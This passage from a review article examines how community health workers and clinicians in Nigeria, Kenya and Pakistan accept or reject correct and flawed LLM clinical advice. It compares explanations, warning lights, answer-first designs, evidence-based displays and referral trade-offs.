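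Gains this small could come from people accepting more output, without catching more errors. *How Explainable Artificial Intelligence Can Increase or Decrease Clinicians’ Trust in AI*, an earlier review by Rosenbacke, Melhus and colleagues (2024), shows that little of the older medical research could have distinguished between these outcomes. Of the ten studies of clinicians' trust it found, explanations increased trust in five, had no clear effect in three, and could either raise or lower it in two. In one of those last two, with 41 physicians and pharmacists, explanations made people more inclined to accept the AI's recommendations but did not help them identify the incorrect ones.

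## What happens in clinics in poorer countries when AI advice is wrong?

Health workers in poorer countries reject some wrong AI advice, but they also reject a lot of correct advice. In a Nigerian trial, they followed good and bad suggestions at almost the same rate. Clinical officers in Kenya were somewhat better at telling good suggestions from bad ones, and their more common mistake was to ignore good advice.

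The Nigerian and Kenyan studies compared care with and without AI advice, and a Pakistani trial compared sound advice with flawed advice. None gave some workers advice with an explanation and others the same advice without one, so they can't show whether explanations helped anyone catch an error.

*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes the instructions behind AI Consult, the Kenyan tool that comments on a clinical officer's notes. The model has to return a colour showing how serious the problem is, a rationale for that colour and an action to consider. The officers who ignored good alerts or followed bad ones were therefore using a tool that gives reasons.

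### Which suggestions did Nigerian health workers follow?

Abaluck, Pless and colleagues tested the "second opinion" tool for Nigerian community health extension workers (CHEWs) in two private clinics in the city of Kano between January and May 2025 (*Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?*, 2026). Twenty-one CHEWs saw 660 patients. For each patient, the CHEW wrote a care plan, sent it to an LLM through the electronic record, read the feedback and wrote a revised plan. A physician then examined the same patient independently and decided the actual treatment, so the AI's mistakes could not harm anyone.

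The conditions favoured rejecting bad advice. Each CHEW had already committed to her own plan, and the researchers had trained them to treat the feedback as possibly flawed and adopt only what they agreed with.

The LLM suggested an average of 3.8 changes per patient, despite instructions to be concise. Abaluck and colleagues used another model, GPT-5, to classify whether each change would bring the CHEW's plan closer to the physician's or take it further away. By that standard, 53% of the suggestions were helpful, 35% were unhelpful and the rest were unclear. GPT-5 also marked which ones the CHEW had followed. The percentages below are the number of suggestions followed divided by the number made, and $d'$ again measures discrimination, where zero means no ability to tell good suggestions from bad ones.

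| Type of suggestion | Followed if it moved the plan closer to the physician's | Followed if it moved the plan further away | $d'$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 37% | 34% | 0.10 |
| Prescriptions | 52% | 35% | 0.43 |
| Laboratory tests | 48% | 45% | 0.08 |
| Care advice for the patient | 34% | 11% | 0.78 |
| History and examination | 24% | 23% | 0.05 |

Overall, the CHEWs barely distinguished between helpful and unhelpful suggestions. They did better with prescriptions, and better still with care advice, such as telling a patient to drink plenty of fluids. However, the care advice result is based on only about 100 unhelpful suggestions. They did little better than chance with laboratory tests.

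One possible reason for the difference is that the clinics train CHEWs in rules meant to prevent the overuse of antibiotics and malaria drugs, so a suggested prescription that breaks a rule may stand out, while an extra blood test rarely looks like a mistake. Abaluck and colleagues did not test this explanation.

Having CHEWs review the AI's suggestions brought plans only slightly closer to the physician's than following every suggestion would have. If changes to the history and examination are left out and all other suggestions count equally, the CHEWs' choices brought each plan closer by a net 0.17 changes, compared with 0.15 for following everything. Their choices did better on prescriptions, gaining 0.10 changes compared with 0.06, but the CHEWs lost most of that advantage by ignoring good care advice.

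### What the advice did to the plans

The CHEWs changed their prescriptions for 54% of patients, but the plans hardly improved. Physicians who didn't know which plan was which found something inappropriate in 64% of the first plans and 63% of the revised ones. The revised plans were slightly less likely to omit a medicine or a care instruction the patient needed. They also included more tests that the physicians thought unlikely to be useful, about 10 per 100 patients, up from 8.

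The laboratory results were similar. After reading the feedback, the CHEWs added a net 27 tests for anaemia and 15 for urinary tract infection, but only two of these 42 would have been positive. They also dropped 30 malaria tests that would have been negative, which was an improvement because the study took place in the dry season, when malaria is uncommon.

One CHEW also removed a malaria test from her plan but kept the malaria drug. The LLM's advice was to make sure the test was positive before starting treatment. The patient's test was positive, so the treatment would have been right by luck. Researchers usually sort responses to advice into accepting and rejecting, but this CHEW seems to have misread correct advice.

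At the time of the visits, CHEWs reported that the LLM had made a mistake in 0.5% of them and had helped them provide better care in 95%. Yet when they left the study, 10 of the 18 who answered the question agreed that the LLM's feedback had contained errors. Abaluck and colleagues suspect that CHEWs reported few errors partly because the form required a written explanation for each one.

### How good was the physician's plan as a standard?

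The physician's plan is an imperfect answer key. About 11% of the patients screened for anaemia had it, and the physicians failed to order a test for nearly all of them. If the LLM had suggested testing one of those patients, GPT-5 would probably have marked the suggestion as unhelpful because it wasn't in the physician's plan. (The LLM wasn't good at finding these patients either, since only one of the 27 extra anaemia tests would have been positive.)

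Doctors also disagreed about how much the LLM had helped. Academic physicians reviewed the notes for 59 patients, chosen because the treating physician had rated the first plan as harmful or had seen a large change between the two plans. They found errors in 63% of the first plans, a share that fell by 16 percentage points after LLM feedback. The treating physicians saw no clear improvement for the same patients.

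Much of the disagreement seems to concern people with uncontrolled high blood pressure, for whom the LLM often recommended more care. The academics may have understood the long-term risks better, but the treating physicians had met the patients and may have doubted that more aggressive treatment would work for them. If the academics were right, some of the advice in the "further away" column was good.

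GPT-5 may also have labelled some suggestions wrongly. Random labelling mistakes would make the two rates in the table look closer than they were, so the CHEWs were probably somewhat better judges than a $d'$ of 0.10 implies. There is still little reason to think they filtered the advice well.

### Kenyan officers mostly ignored good advice

In Kenya, most of the AI advice was sound. Agweyu and colleagues randomly assigned 52 clinical officers to use AI Consult and 51 to work without it, and enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included returning with unresolved symptoms, needing unplanned hospital or emergency care, and harm such as a missed diagnosis or death.

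Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the other group. After adjustment for differences between clinics and between officers, the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI, but the plausible range was from 45% lower to 8% higher. The trial was designed to detect a halving of treatment failure. Its results suggest that a large benefit is unlikely but a small one is possible.

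Patient outcomes don't show what happened when the advice was wrong. The best evidence on that is the expert panel's review of 1,000 red alerts, which found 42 pieces of unsafe or inappropriate advice. The panel also judged that the officers' decisions about whether to follow the advice were unjustified in 716 of the 1,000 cases.

That figure could suggest that officers were accepting dangerous advice without thinking. The paper's flow diagram shows that this was rare:

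| Panel's view of the advice | Followed fully | Followed partly | Not followed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Definitely or mostly safe | 180 | 532 | 206 | 918 |
| Neutral | 6 | 25 | 9 | 40 |
| Somewhat or clearly unsafe | 9 | 16 | 17 | 42 |

Most of the 716 unjustified decisions were under-reliance. Officers followed the advice only partly in 487 of them and not at all in 214. They followed it fully in the other 15, which are probably the same 15 cases in which officers fully followed neutral or unsafe advice.

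Over-reliance was rare mainly because the alerts rarely contained unsafe advice. When they did, officers followed at least part of it in 25 of 42 cases (60%), compared with 78% for safe advice. This gives a $d'$ of about 0.5, which suggests some ability to tell safe advice from unsafe. But officers followed unsafe advice in full about as often as safe advice (21% and 20%). Even among the 11 pieces of advice that the panel considered clearly unsafe, they followed three in full and two in part.

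These rates are uncertain because there were only 42 unsafe cases. For example, officers rejected 40% of the unsafe advice outright, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 27% to 55%.

Partial adherence is also hard to interpret. An officer who adopted only the harmless half of a bad recommendation did the right thing, but the table doesn't distinguish this from adopting the dangerous half. An officer may also have had a good reason for leaving out part of sound advice, such as the clinic not stocking a drug, and the panel may have judged the decision unjustified because the reason wasn't in the record. Clinicians who answered a survey by Korom and colleagues asked for advice that took account of locally available drugs. One complained that the tool advised against injections even after the notes said the patient was vomiting everything.

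### How often was the Kenyan advice unsafe?

Estimates of the tool's error rate have depended on who was checking. In 2024, when clinicians still had to press a button to ask for advice, Penda Health's own staff reviewed 100 randomly chosen cases. Korom and colleagues report that the reviewers found no unsafe advice in 99 cases and that the remaining case lacked enough information to judge.

*Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a less favourable review by an outside panel of physicians, who found actively harmful recommendations in 115 (7.8%) of 1,469 records from July to September 2024. At that rate, Penda's staff should have found about eight in their own review. Chance is very unlikely to explain the difference. The panel may have used a stricter definition of harm, or the tool's behaviour may have changed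 between the two reviews. A clinic would reach very different conclusions from the two reports about how closely its staff should check a tool.

Clinicians left their notes unchanged in 62% of the encounters the panel reviewed, even though almost all of the guidance agreed with local guidelines. Lack of detail was not the reason, since one option in that version returned several paragraphs on possible diagnoses, tests, missing information and treatment, according to *Mixed-methods evaluation of clinician experiences and adoption patterns*.

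### Errors that raised no alert

An AI tool can also be wrong by missing a problem. AI Consult shows only a green tick when it finds no problem, so the officer has no explanation to read or question.

Korom and colleagues had 108 physicians rate the notes from 5,666 visits. The physicians found a meaningful diagnostic error in 46% of the visits where the tool's last comment on the diagnosis was red, and in 21% of those where it was green. For treatment, the figures were 68% and 34%. The colours were therefore informative, but the physicians still found errors in about a third of the treatment plans that the tool approved.

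Some of these errors may be differences of opinion, since two physicians who rated the same visit often disagreed about whether it contained an error. Patient safety reports include clearer examples. In one, a woman in the first three months of pregnancy received a drug that is unsafe at that stage, and the tool did not suggest a safer one. In another, the tool did not prevent a clinician from missing a positive test for *H. pylori*, a stomach infection.

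Explanations can't help much with errors like these, because the tool shows the officer no claim to examine, and the green tick gives her little reason to look further.

### Did reasons or coaching change what clinicians did?

The study by Korom and colleagues covered 39,849 visits to the same chain of clinics between January and April 2025, shortly before the trial. In the study, 57 clinicians used AI Consult and 49 worked without it. During the main part of the study, physicians who didn't know which visits involved AI found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors in the AI group. OpenAI, whose model the tool uses, funded the study and took part in the analysis.

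At first, the alerts had much less effect. Penda tracked how many visits were "left in red", meaning that at least one of the tool's final comments was still a red alert. It could also calculate this for clinicians without access to the tool, because the software ran invisibly during their visits. The rate started at 35% to 40% in both groups, so clinicians who could see the alerts were barely more likely to fix the problem than those who couldn't.

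Penda then made the tool faster and campaigned for clinicians to use it. Respected colleagues coached them, and managers sent each clinician her left-in-red rate and her rank among the others. The left-in-red rate fell to 20% in the AI group and stayed at about 40% in the other group. The reduction in treatment errors grew from 4% in the first month, which could have been chance, to 13%.

The tool was designed to give reasons throughout, but clinicians made little use of them in the first month. Reasons alone were therefore not enough to make clinicians act on sound advice. The study can't separate the effect of the coaching from the effects of faster software and more practice.

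The campaign also came close to monitoring that could discourage workers from rebutting an AI. The left-in-red rate counts every unresolved red alert as a failure, even one a clinician was right to reject. If 4% of red alerts contain unsafe advice, a clinician with perfect judgement would rank below a colleague who obeyed every alert. Since most alerts were sound, the campaign probably prevented more errors than it caused. But Korom and colleagues did not report whether clinicians became less willing to reject bad alerts, the most likely harm from such a ranking.

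Clinicians also seemed to learn from the alerts. The share of visits in which the tool's first comment on any part of the notes was red fell from 45% to 35% in the AI group, and stayed at 45% to 50% in the other group. Korom and colleagues take this as a sign that clinicians had learned to avoid common mistakes. The clinicians may also have learned to write notes that satisfied the tool, which would help patients less.

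The researchers in the later trial added no incentives to use the tool, and the panel still rated the AI group's diagnoses, treatment plans and notes more highly. But neither Kenyan study found a clear benefit for patients. In the earlier one, 3.8% of patients in the AI group said they weren't feeling better after about a week, compared with 4.3% in the other group, a difference that could be due to chance.

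The Nigerian results suggest some caution about better notes, because reviewers who read the records saw more improvement than physicians who had met the patients. An LLM may improve how a care plan reads more than how well it suits the patient. The panels in both Kenyan studies worked from written records, so they may have missed this difference.

### Planted errors in Pakistan

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025) describes an experiment in which researchers added errors to the AI's advice on purpose, whereas those in Nigeria and Kenya had to wait for the AI to make mistakes. Qazi and colleagues recruited 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course on using LLMs, including how to evaluate their output critically. Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's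 recommendations and the usual medical references. For half of the physicians, the recommendations contained errors in three of the six cases.

The trial's registration, *Trust or Verify?* (2025), describes a scoring system that gave physicians points for plausible diagnoses, the evidence they gave for and against each one, and sensible next steps. Physicians who received some flawed recommendations scored 73.3% on average, compared with 84.9% for those who received none. The difference was 14 percentage points after adjustment. Physicians who received flawed recommendations were also less likely to choose the best diagnosis, by 18 percentage points after adjustment.

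The 14-point drop is an average over all six cases, so the drop on the three cases with flawed advice was probably larger. If the errors didn't affect scores on the three cases with sound advice, scores on the other three fell by about 28 points. According to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, so the drop among those who read the flawed advice may have been larger still.

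Qazi and colleagues conclude that the errors caused automation bias. That is plausible, but the experiment can't show how much of the fall in scores it caused, because every physician had access to AI advice. Suppose a physician would score 70% on a case alone and 90% with correct advice. If she gets flawed advice and rejects it completely, she still scores 70%, 20 points below a colleague with correct advice, even though she hasn't deferred to the AI at all. A third group working without AI would have shown how much of the fall came from following bad advice and how much from lacking good advice.

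All the physicians had taken the course, so the trial also can't say whether the training reduced the damage. It does show that trained doctors with other references to hand did not make up for the errors. Nor did being told that the LLM could be wrong make the Nigerian CHEWs good at choosing among its suggestions. (*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a 2026 trial with 72 AI-trained physicians, tested warning signals instead.)

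The physicians in Pakistan had about 12 minutes per case, roughly as long as a typical consultation in the Kenyan trial, but no patient to examine or talk to. Community health workers have less training than these physicians and usually fewer reference materials, so they would probably find similar errors harder to catch in written cases.

### When the clinic leaves no room to check

Poor timing can make it hard for health workers to act on AI advice, or to question it, however well they understand it. Penda first set AI Consult to comment only when the patient left for the laboratory or the pharmacy. By then, the clinician had often explained the plan to the patient and found it awkward to take back. Some clinicians also wrote their notes after the patient had gone to collect the medicine, so the alert came too late. Penda had to change when the tool ran and ask clinicians to write their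 notes during the visit.

Checking the tool's advice also takes time. In the study by Korom and colleagues, the typical visit lasted 16.4 minutes with the tool and 13.0 without it, and the gap was widest when the tool commented most often. In the later trial, the typical consultation lasted 11 minutes in both groups. The two studies may have measured time differently, but if officers spend no longer with a patient when the tool is on, they probably aren't doing much extra checking.

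Sometimes the advice may not reach the clinician. During the first month of the earlier study, an infant with vomiting, fever and low oxygen died after a visit in which AI Consult had produced several red alerts with advice to recheck the child's breathing and give oxygen. The alerts were not reliably visible at that stage, and Korom and colleagues could not establish whether the clinician had seen them.

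Clinics had similar problems with AI before LLMs. In 2020, Beede and colleagues at Google described how nurses in Thai clinics used AI to screen photographs for diabetic retinopathy, damage to the back of the eye caused by diabetes. Many of the clinics had no properly darkened room for the photographs, and the system rejected about a fifth of the images because their quality was too low. Slow internet connections added delays. Patients whose images were rejected had to see a specialist, often at another clinic on another day. This frustrated nurses when they could see no sign of disease in the photograph, because their own reading didn't count.

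## What might work better than an explanation alone?

The best-supported alternative is a warning that a particular piece of AI advice may be wrong. In a trial in Pakistan, physicians who saw such warnings diagnosed better than those who didn't. Researchers have also tried two other approaches, with mixed results: making people answer before they see the AI's output, and replacing the AI's recommendation with evidence for and against each possible answer. None of these experiments involved community health workers.

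### Warning lights from other AI systems

Qazi and colleagues had already found that planted errors in an LLM's advice lowered the scores of physicians trained to judge such advice. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, they tested a way to reduce this effect. Seventy-two physicians with AI training worked through six written cases and could open a ChatGPT-5.1 recommendation for each. The researchers had put a serious error into three of the recommendations.

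One group of physicians saw only ChatGPT's recommendations. A second group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical tests and a red, orange or green light for each recommendation. Reviewers who didn't know which group a physician was in scored the answers. The second group scored 7.6 percentage points higher, though the true difference could plausibly be between 1.4 and 13.9 points.

According to the trial's registration, three LLMs (Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1) each rated their confidence in the recommendation, and the average set the light's colour. An average below ChatGPT's usual accuracy gave a red light, full confidence from all three gave a green one, and anything in between gave orange. For example, if the usual accuracy were 85%, ratings of 95%, 90% and 40% would average 75% and turn the light red.

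The light shows physicians which recommendations deserve extra time, but gives no reasons. Unlike an explanation, it is partly independent of the advice, because two of the three ratings come from other companies' models.

The 7.6-point gain is an average over all six cases, so it doesn't show that physicians rejected more wrong advice. If the warnings helped only in the three cases with errors, the gain there was about 15 points. But a green light may also have encouraged physicians to use good advice, in which case the gain on the flawed cases was smaller. Those cases probably left plenty of room for improvement, given the damage planted errors did in the earlier experiment. The trial also combined the accuracy figure with the light, so either one could have produced most of the benefit.

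### When the raters make the same mistake

One of the three raters, GPT-5.1, was rating advice that it had written. This probably mattered little in the trial, because the researchers, not GPT-5.1, had added the errors. In a clinic, the errors would be its own, and whatever led it to a wrong answer could also lead it to approve that answer. The other two models could make the same mistake, because they were trained on much of the same text. If all three follow a treatment guideline that doesn't suit local conditions, the light may turn green on bad advice. The worker would then see what looks like agreement between independent experts, and people in the used-car experiment treated agreement between just two predictions as proof.

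The trial also made errors far more common than they should be in practice. Suppose that the raters give a red light to 75% of wrong recommendations and 5% of right ones. For 1,000 recommendations, the results would be:

| | Half the advice is wrong, as in the trial | 4% of the advice is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong recommendations with a red light | 375 of 500 | 30 of 40 |
| Right recommendations with a red light | 25 of 500 | 48 of 960 |
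| Share of red lights that mark an error | 94% | 38% |

A physician in the trial could have rejected everything marked red and done well. A clinical officer who did the same with a tool that is wrong 4% of the time would reject 48 good recommendations and 30 bad ones in every 1,000. If the raters also made the same mistake as the tool in half of the cases they would otherwise have caught, only 24% of red lights would mark an error, and 25 of the 40 wrong recommendations would carry an orange or green light. Health workers in a clinic should therefore treat a red light as a reason to check the advice, not to reject it.

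CHWs in the jaundice study associated red with danger, so they might think a red light beside "moderate jaundice" means that the baby is very ill, rather than that the result is doubtful. Words such as "Check this result" would be safer.

### Answering before the AI does

Cognitive forcing means interrupting people so that they think before they accept an answer. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested three ways of doing this. Participants gave their own answer before seeing the AI's suggestion, waited 30 seconds for it, or had to press a button to see it. The 199 people in this online experiment looked at photographs of meals and chose a replacement for the ingredient highest in carbohydrates. A simulated AI identified that ingredient correctly for 75% of the meals and gave reasons for the replacements it suggested.

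| | No AI | Suggestion and reasons shown at once | Cognitive forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found the right ingredient, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Found the right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI's wrong choice | – | 64% | 48% |

Cognitive forcing helped people catch the AI's errors, but they still did much worse on the meals the AI got wrong than people who had no AI. Their overall accuracy hardly changed, so they probably did slightly worse when the AI was right (roughly 67%, compared with 72%). The benefits were more consistent among people who enjoy demanding mental work. When the AI was wrong, participants did best with the designs they liked and trusted least.

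Recent medical tests have been less encouraging. In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) asked 48 physicians and final-year medical students to classify 40 heart recordings as normal or abnormal. Participants read that the AI was 96% accurate, but the researchers lowered its accuracy from 90% on the first ten recordings to 60%, then 50% and finally 0%. Half of the participants had to classify each recording before seeing the AI's answer.

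Participants using the AI were right 81% of the time on the first ten recordings and 58% on the last ten. Answering before seeing the AI's answer made no difference overall. On the last ten, the people who answered first were right 52% of the time, compared with 65% for those who saw the AI's answer first. Their initial answers were about as accurate as before, so they were changing correct answers to wrong ones. Only six of the 48 participants reported without prompting that the AI had become less reliable.

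The result on the last ten recordings may not apply elsewhere, because the AI was wrong every time, which is unusual, and the researchers had also paired each sound with a picture of a different recording. But the participants who answered first became less confident in their initial answers while their accuracy held steady. Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that the advertised 96% accuracy led people to doubt themselves instead of the AI. An accuracy figure like the one in the Pakistani trial could therefore make workers easier to mislead if it comes from a benchmark and the tool does worse in a village.

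*AI Watchdog* (2026) cites an experiment in which 373 people judged psychiatric patients' risk of violence. Three forcing designs also failed there to reduce the bias that AI recommendations introduced.

*Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* found that showing people only part of an explanation, so that they had to work out the rest, reduced over-reliance. But the tasks were finding the shortest route through a network and correcting spelling and grammar, where people can check an answer directly. A CHW often can't do that with a diagnosis.

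A tool that collects the worker's answer first should keep that answer from the AI. *From Tool to Teammate* found that, in a sample of 58 cases, an AI that had seen the clinician's three diagnoses repeated all three 48% of the time, compared with 3% for an AI that diagnosed the cases independently. A second opinion that copies the first gives the worker false reassurance. AI Consult, the Kenyan tool, reads the clinical officer's diagnosis before it comments, so it may have this problem. A developer could have the model make its own diagnosis from the symptoms before it sees the officer's.

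Health workers may at least reassure patients by making their own assessment before looking at the AI's output. *Effects of Type and Timing of Clinician-Facing AI Support on Patient Trust* found that people were no longer averse to diagnostic AI when the physician in a written scenario had done this.

### Evidence instead of a recommendation

In *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!*, Miller (2023) objects that cognitive forcing still gives people reasons for only one answer, the AI's. He proposes "evaluative AI", which doesn't have to recommend anything. The software narrows down the possibilities, the user picks one to examine, and the software shows the evidence for and against it.

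Miller illustrates this with a skin lesion that could be any of seven conditions. The software highlights the three most likely. If the doctor chooses basal cell carcinoma, a type of skin cancer, the screen lists the lesion's colour, its position on the back, scarring and occasional bleeding as evidence in favour. It lists the asymmetric shape, itching and recent change of colour as evidence against. *Visual Evaluative AI* (2024) presents a working tool of this kind for photographs of skin.

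One way to score the evidence is called weight of evidence. It compares how likely a finding $e$ is if a hypothesis $h$ is true with how likely it is if $h$ is false:

$$\text{weight}(h:e)=\log\frac{P(e\mid h)}{P(e\mid \text{not } h)}$$

Suppose 30% of children with pneumonia draw in the lower chest wall when they breathe, compared with 3% of other sick children. The sign is 10 times as common in children with pneumonia, so it is strong evidence for the disease. Its absence is about 0.7 times as common in them (70% compared with 97%), so it is only weak evidence against pneumonia. A community health worker who sees both comparisons would know not to rule out pneumonia just because the chest looks normal.

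*From Evidence to Decision* (Le and colleagues, 2024) reports the most favourable test. In it, 302 lay people judged whether houses had a low, medium or high price. One group saw the AI's prediction and the evidence for it. Another saw the evidence for and against each price, but not the prediction. The AI was wrong about half of the 12 houses. When it was wrong, people who saw its prediction agreed with it 74% of the time, compared with 53% for people who saw only the evidence. When it was right, people who saw only the evidence disagreed with it slightly more often (24%, compared with 18%). The two groups took about the same time.

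Discrimination improved, with $d'$ rising from about 0.3 to 0.6. But at these rates, the extra disagreement does more harm than good once the AI is right more than about 76% of the time, and many medical tools are more accurate than that.

Evidence can also mislead. In a smaller follow-up, Le and colleagues asked people to explain their choices. For one house, the evidence pointed to a medium price, but the right answer was high. Every participant who saw the evidence for all three prices chose medium. A child with malaria whose symptoms all suggest pneumonia would pose the same problem.

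Two other experiments found no gain in accuracy. In *An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework*, Kornowicz (2024) asked 375 people in Germany to judge whether strangers earned more than the median income. Participants who could open evidence for and against an answer did no better than those given a plain recommendation or no help. Only 63% of those who could open the evidence did so every time. Each person judged only four strangers, so the experiment could have missed a modest effect.

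Benk and Miller gave 290 people word puzzles that asked whether a set of words contained a particular theme. Accuracy was similar whether or not people saw an AI recommendation. But those who saw one needed less evidence to say the theme was there, and the shift was largest when the recommendation came with an explanation. People who explored the evidence without a recommendation needed about as much evidence as people working without AI. Requiring less evidence can be worthwhile when screening for a dangerous illness, because fewer cases are missed, though there are more unnecessary referrals.

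A simpler option is for the AI to describe a problem without saying what to do about it. *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making* tested this with 438 clinicians and 516 non-experts, who chose between sending medical help and sending the police to people in a mental health crisis. Participants called the police more often for African-American and Muslim men when a biased AI recommended an action, but their decisions stayed unbiased when the same AI only flagged information. However, their own judgement was already sound, so they were right to ignore the AI. The experiment doesn't show that people would use a flag when they needed it.

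Some clinicians dislike having to interpret evidence themselves. In interviews for *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025), which designed AI displays for treating injured children, one emergency physician complained that "medium risk" didn't make clear whether the treatment was recommended. Evaluative AI suits a clinical officer, who can suggest a diagnosis and test it, better than an ASHA, who may not have a diagnosis to suggest.

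If developers show evidence, they should probably keep it separate from the AI's prose. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) asked 208 lay people to decide whether to accept an AI's verdicts on factual claims. Participants found the source documents more useful than anything else on the screen, but used them less when the AI also gave written reasons.

### Copying what workers do with an unclear test

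Okolo and colleagues suggest an approach closer to CHWs' own practice, in which an app copies how the workers handle an unclear rapid test (repeat, examine, refer). They call this an "uncertainty procedure" and would use examples from CHWs' experience to explain why the app gave one diagnosis and not another, but nobody has tested the idea.

Here is how it might work for a three-day-old baby whose jaundice could be moderate or severe. Under Kramer's rule, yellow soles point to a higher bilirubin level than yellow legs do, so the soles can help to separate the two. A clinician would have to approve the steps:

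1. Before she takes a photograph, the CHW undresses the baby near a window and notes how far down the yellow colour goes. It reaches the shins, but she isn't sure about the soles.
2. She takes the photograph. The app shows "Not sure: moderate or severe", and adds, "The legs look yellow. Yellow soles would make this severe, but the photo does not show them clearly."
3. She photographs the soles once more, in better light. The app keeps both results and doesn't allow a third try, so she can't repeat the scan until it agrees with her.
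4. She looks at the soles again herself, asks the mother whether the baby is feeding, and checks that the baby wakes easily.
5. If the soles look yellow to her or to the app, or the baby feeds badly or is hard to wake, she sends the baby to hospital that day. If she still can't tell, she phones her supervisor, and refers the baby if nobody answers. If the soles are clearly not yellow and the baby is well, she follows the usual protocol for moderate jaundice and returns the next day.

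The explanation in step 2 is useful because it gives the sign that distinguishes the two diagnoses. A list of reasons for "moderate" would have included the yellow legs, which are just as likely in a baby with severe jaundice.

The comparison with a rapid test has limits. A repeated test uses a new kit and a fresh drop of blood, while a second photograph goes through the same network. Retaking the photograph can correct for blur or poor light, but not for a network that measures yellowing inaccurately on dark skin. A failed rapid test is also easy to recognise because its control line doesn't appear. A network produces a score for any photograph, so the procedure starts only if the app can detect that its result is doubtful.

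If the app reports "no jaundice" with high confidence for a sick baby, the CHW never reaches step 3. A safer version would require steps 1 and 4 for every baby, whatever the app's result. Most of the protection would then come from the CHW's own examination, which also works when the app is wrong in an unexpected way.

### What extra checking costs

Extra thinking took little time in most of the experiments. In Benk and Miller's experiment, people who explored evidence took 49 seconds per puzzle, compared with 29 for those who saw a recommendation. In Kornowicz's experiment, the difference was about 10 seconds. But examining a child again takes longer than reading a screen. If a clinical officer sees 30 patients a day and spends two extra minutes on each, she loses an hour.

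Time pressure also affects which design works. *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* cites an experiment in which people under time pressure decided faster, and about as accurately, when they saw the AI's advice before answering. Health workers in the busiest clinics may therefore find it hardest to keep answering before they see the advice.

Alert fatigue, in which people stop reading warnings because most don't matter, is harder to judge because the longest of these experiments had only 40 cases, which a health worker may see in two days. With the error rates in the earlier example, a clinical officer who gets one recommendation for each of 30 patients a day would see about two red lights, and roughly one would mark an error. If the raters wrongly flagged 20% of good advice instead of 5%, she would see nearly seven, still with only one real error among them. Orange lights could be a bigger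 problem. Since green requires full confidence from all three models, most advice might be orange, and workers would soon ignore the colour.

Any design that encourages doubt can also lead people to reject good advice. On the first ten recordings in the heart-sound experiment, the AI was right 90% of the time, but the people using it were right only 81% of the time.

A warning light needs an internet connection and three more LLM responses for every recommendation. When the connection fails, the app should show that the advice is unchecked, because a worker might take the absence of a red light as approval. Workers can answer before seeing the app's advice, and follow the uncertainty procedure, with no connection beyond what the app already uses. A health service could print the steps on a card.

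Referral can be the most burdensome option. Suppose that 20 of 1,000 newborns have severe jaundice, and that an app finds 16 of them but also refers 5% of the others, or 49 babies. Suppose also that CHWs refer any baby who looks severely jaundiced to them, and that by eye alone they would find 14 of the 20 and wrongly refer 10% of the rest. If the app and the CHWs make their mistakes independently, together they find about 19 of the 20 but refer about 142 babies without severe jaundice. Compared with using the app alone, adding the CHWs' check finds about three more sick babies and causes about 93 more unnecessary journeys.

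Severe jaundice can cause permanent brain damage, so this trade-off may be worthwhile where the hospital is a short bus ride away. Where the journey takes a day and costs a week's wages, some families will refuse to go and may be slower to believe the CHW next time. A phone call to a nurse or a second visit the next morning could avoid some of these journeys.

### How the options compare

| Option | What the worker has to do | Evidence | Tested on |
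|---|---|---|---|
| Warning light | Notice the warning and check that advice | One trial with a clear overall gain | AI-trained physicians |
| Answering first | Form a view before seeing the AI's | Mixed; caught more errors in the meal experiment but not with heart sounds | Lay people, physicians and final-year medical students |
| Evidence for and against | Weigh several possible answers | Mixed; one favourable experiment and two with no gain in accuracy | Lay people |
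| Flag without a recommendation | Decide what the flagged information means | One favourable experiment with a biased AI | Clinicians and lay people |
| Uncertainty procedure | Repeat, examine, then refer or ask | None | Nobody |

Fixed checks are closest to a CHW's existing work, but there is no evidence that they help. The best evidence is for a red warning light, which was tested on physicians who could also consult laboratory results and other references. A warning helps only someone who can act on it, and while a physician can reconsider the diagnosis, an ASHA needs to know what to look at next and whom to call. The most promising design for her may therefore be a warning that starts a short, fixed set of checks. Researchers could test it by giving one group of CHWs the warning alone and another group the warning with the checks, then counting how many wrong results each group catches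 and how many babies each refers unnecessarily.
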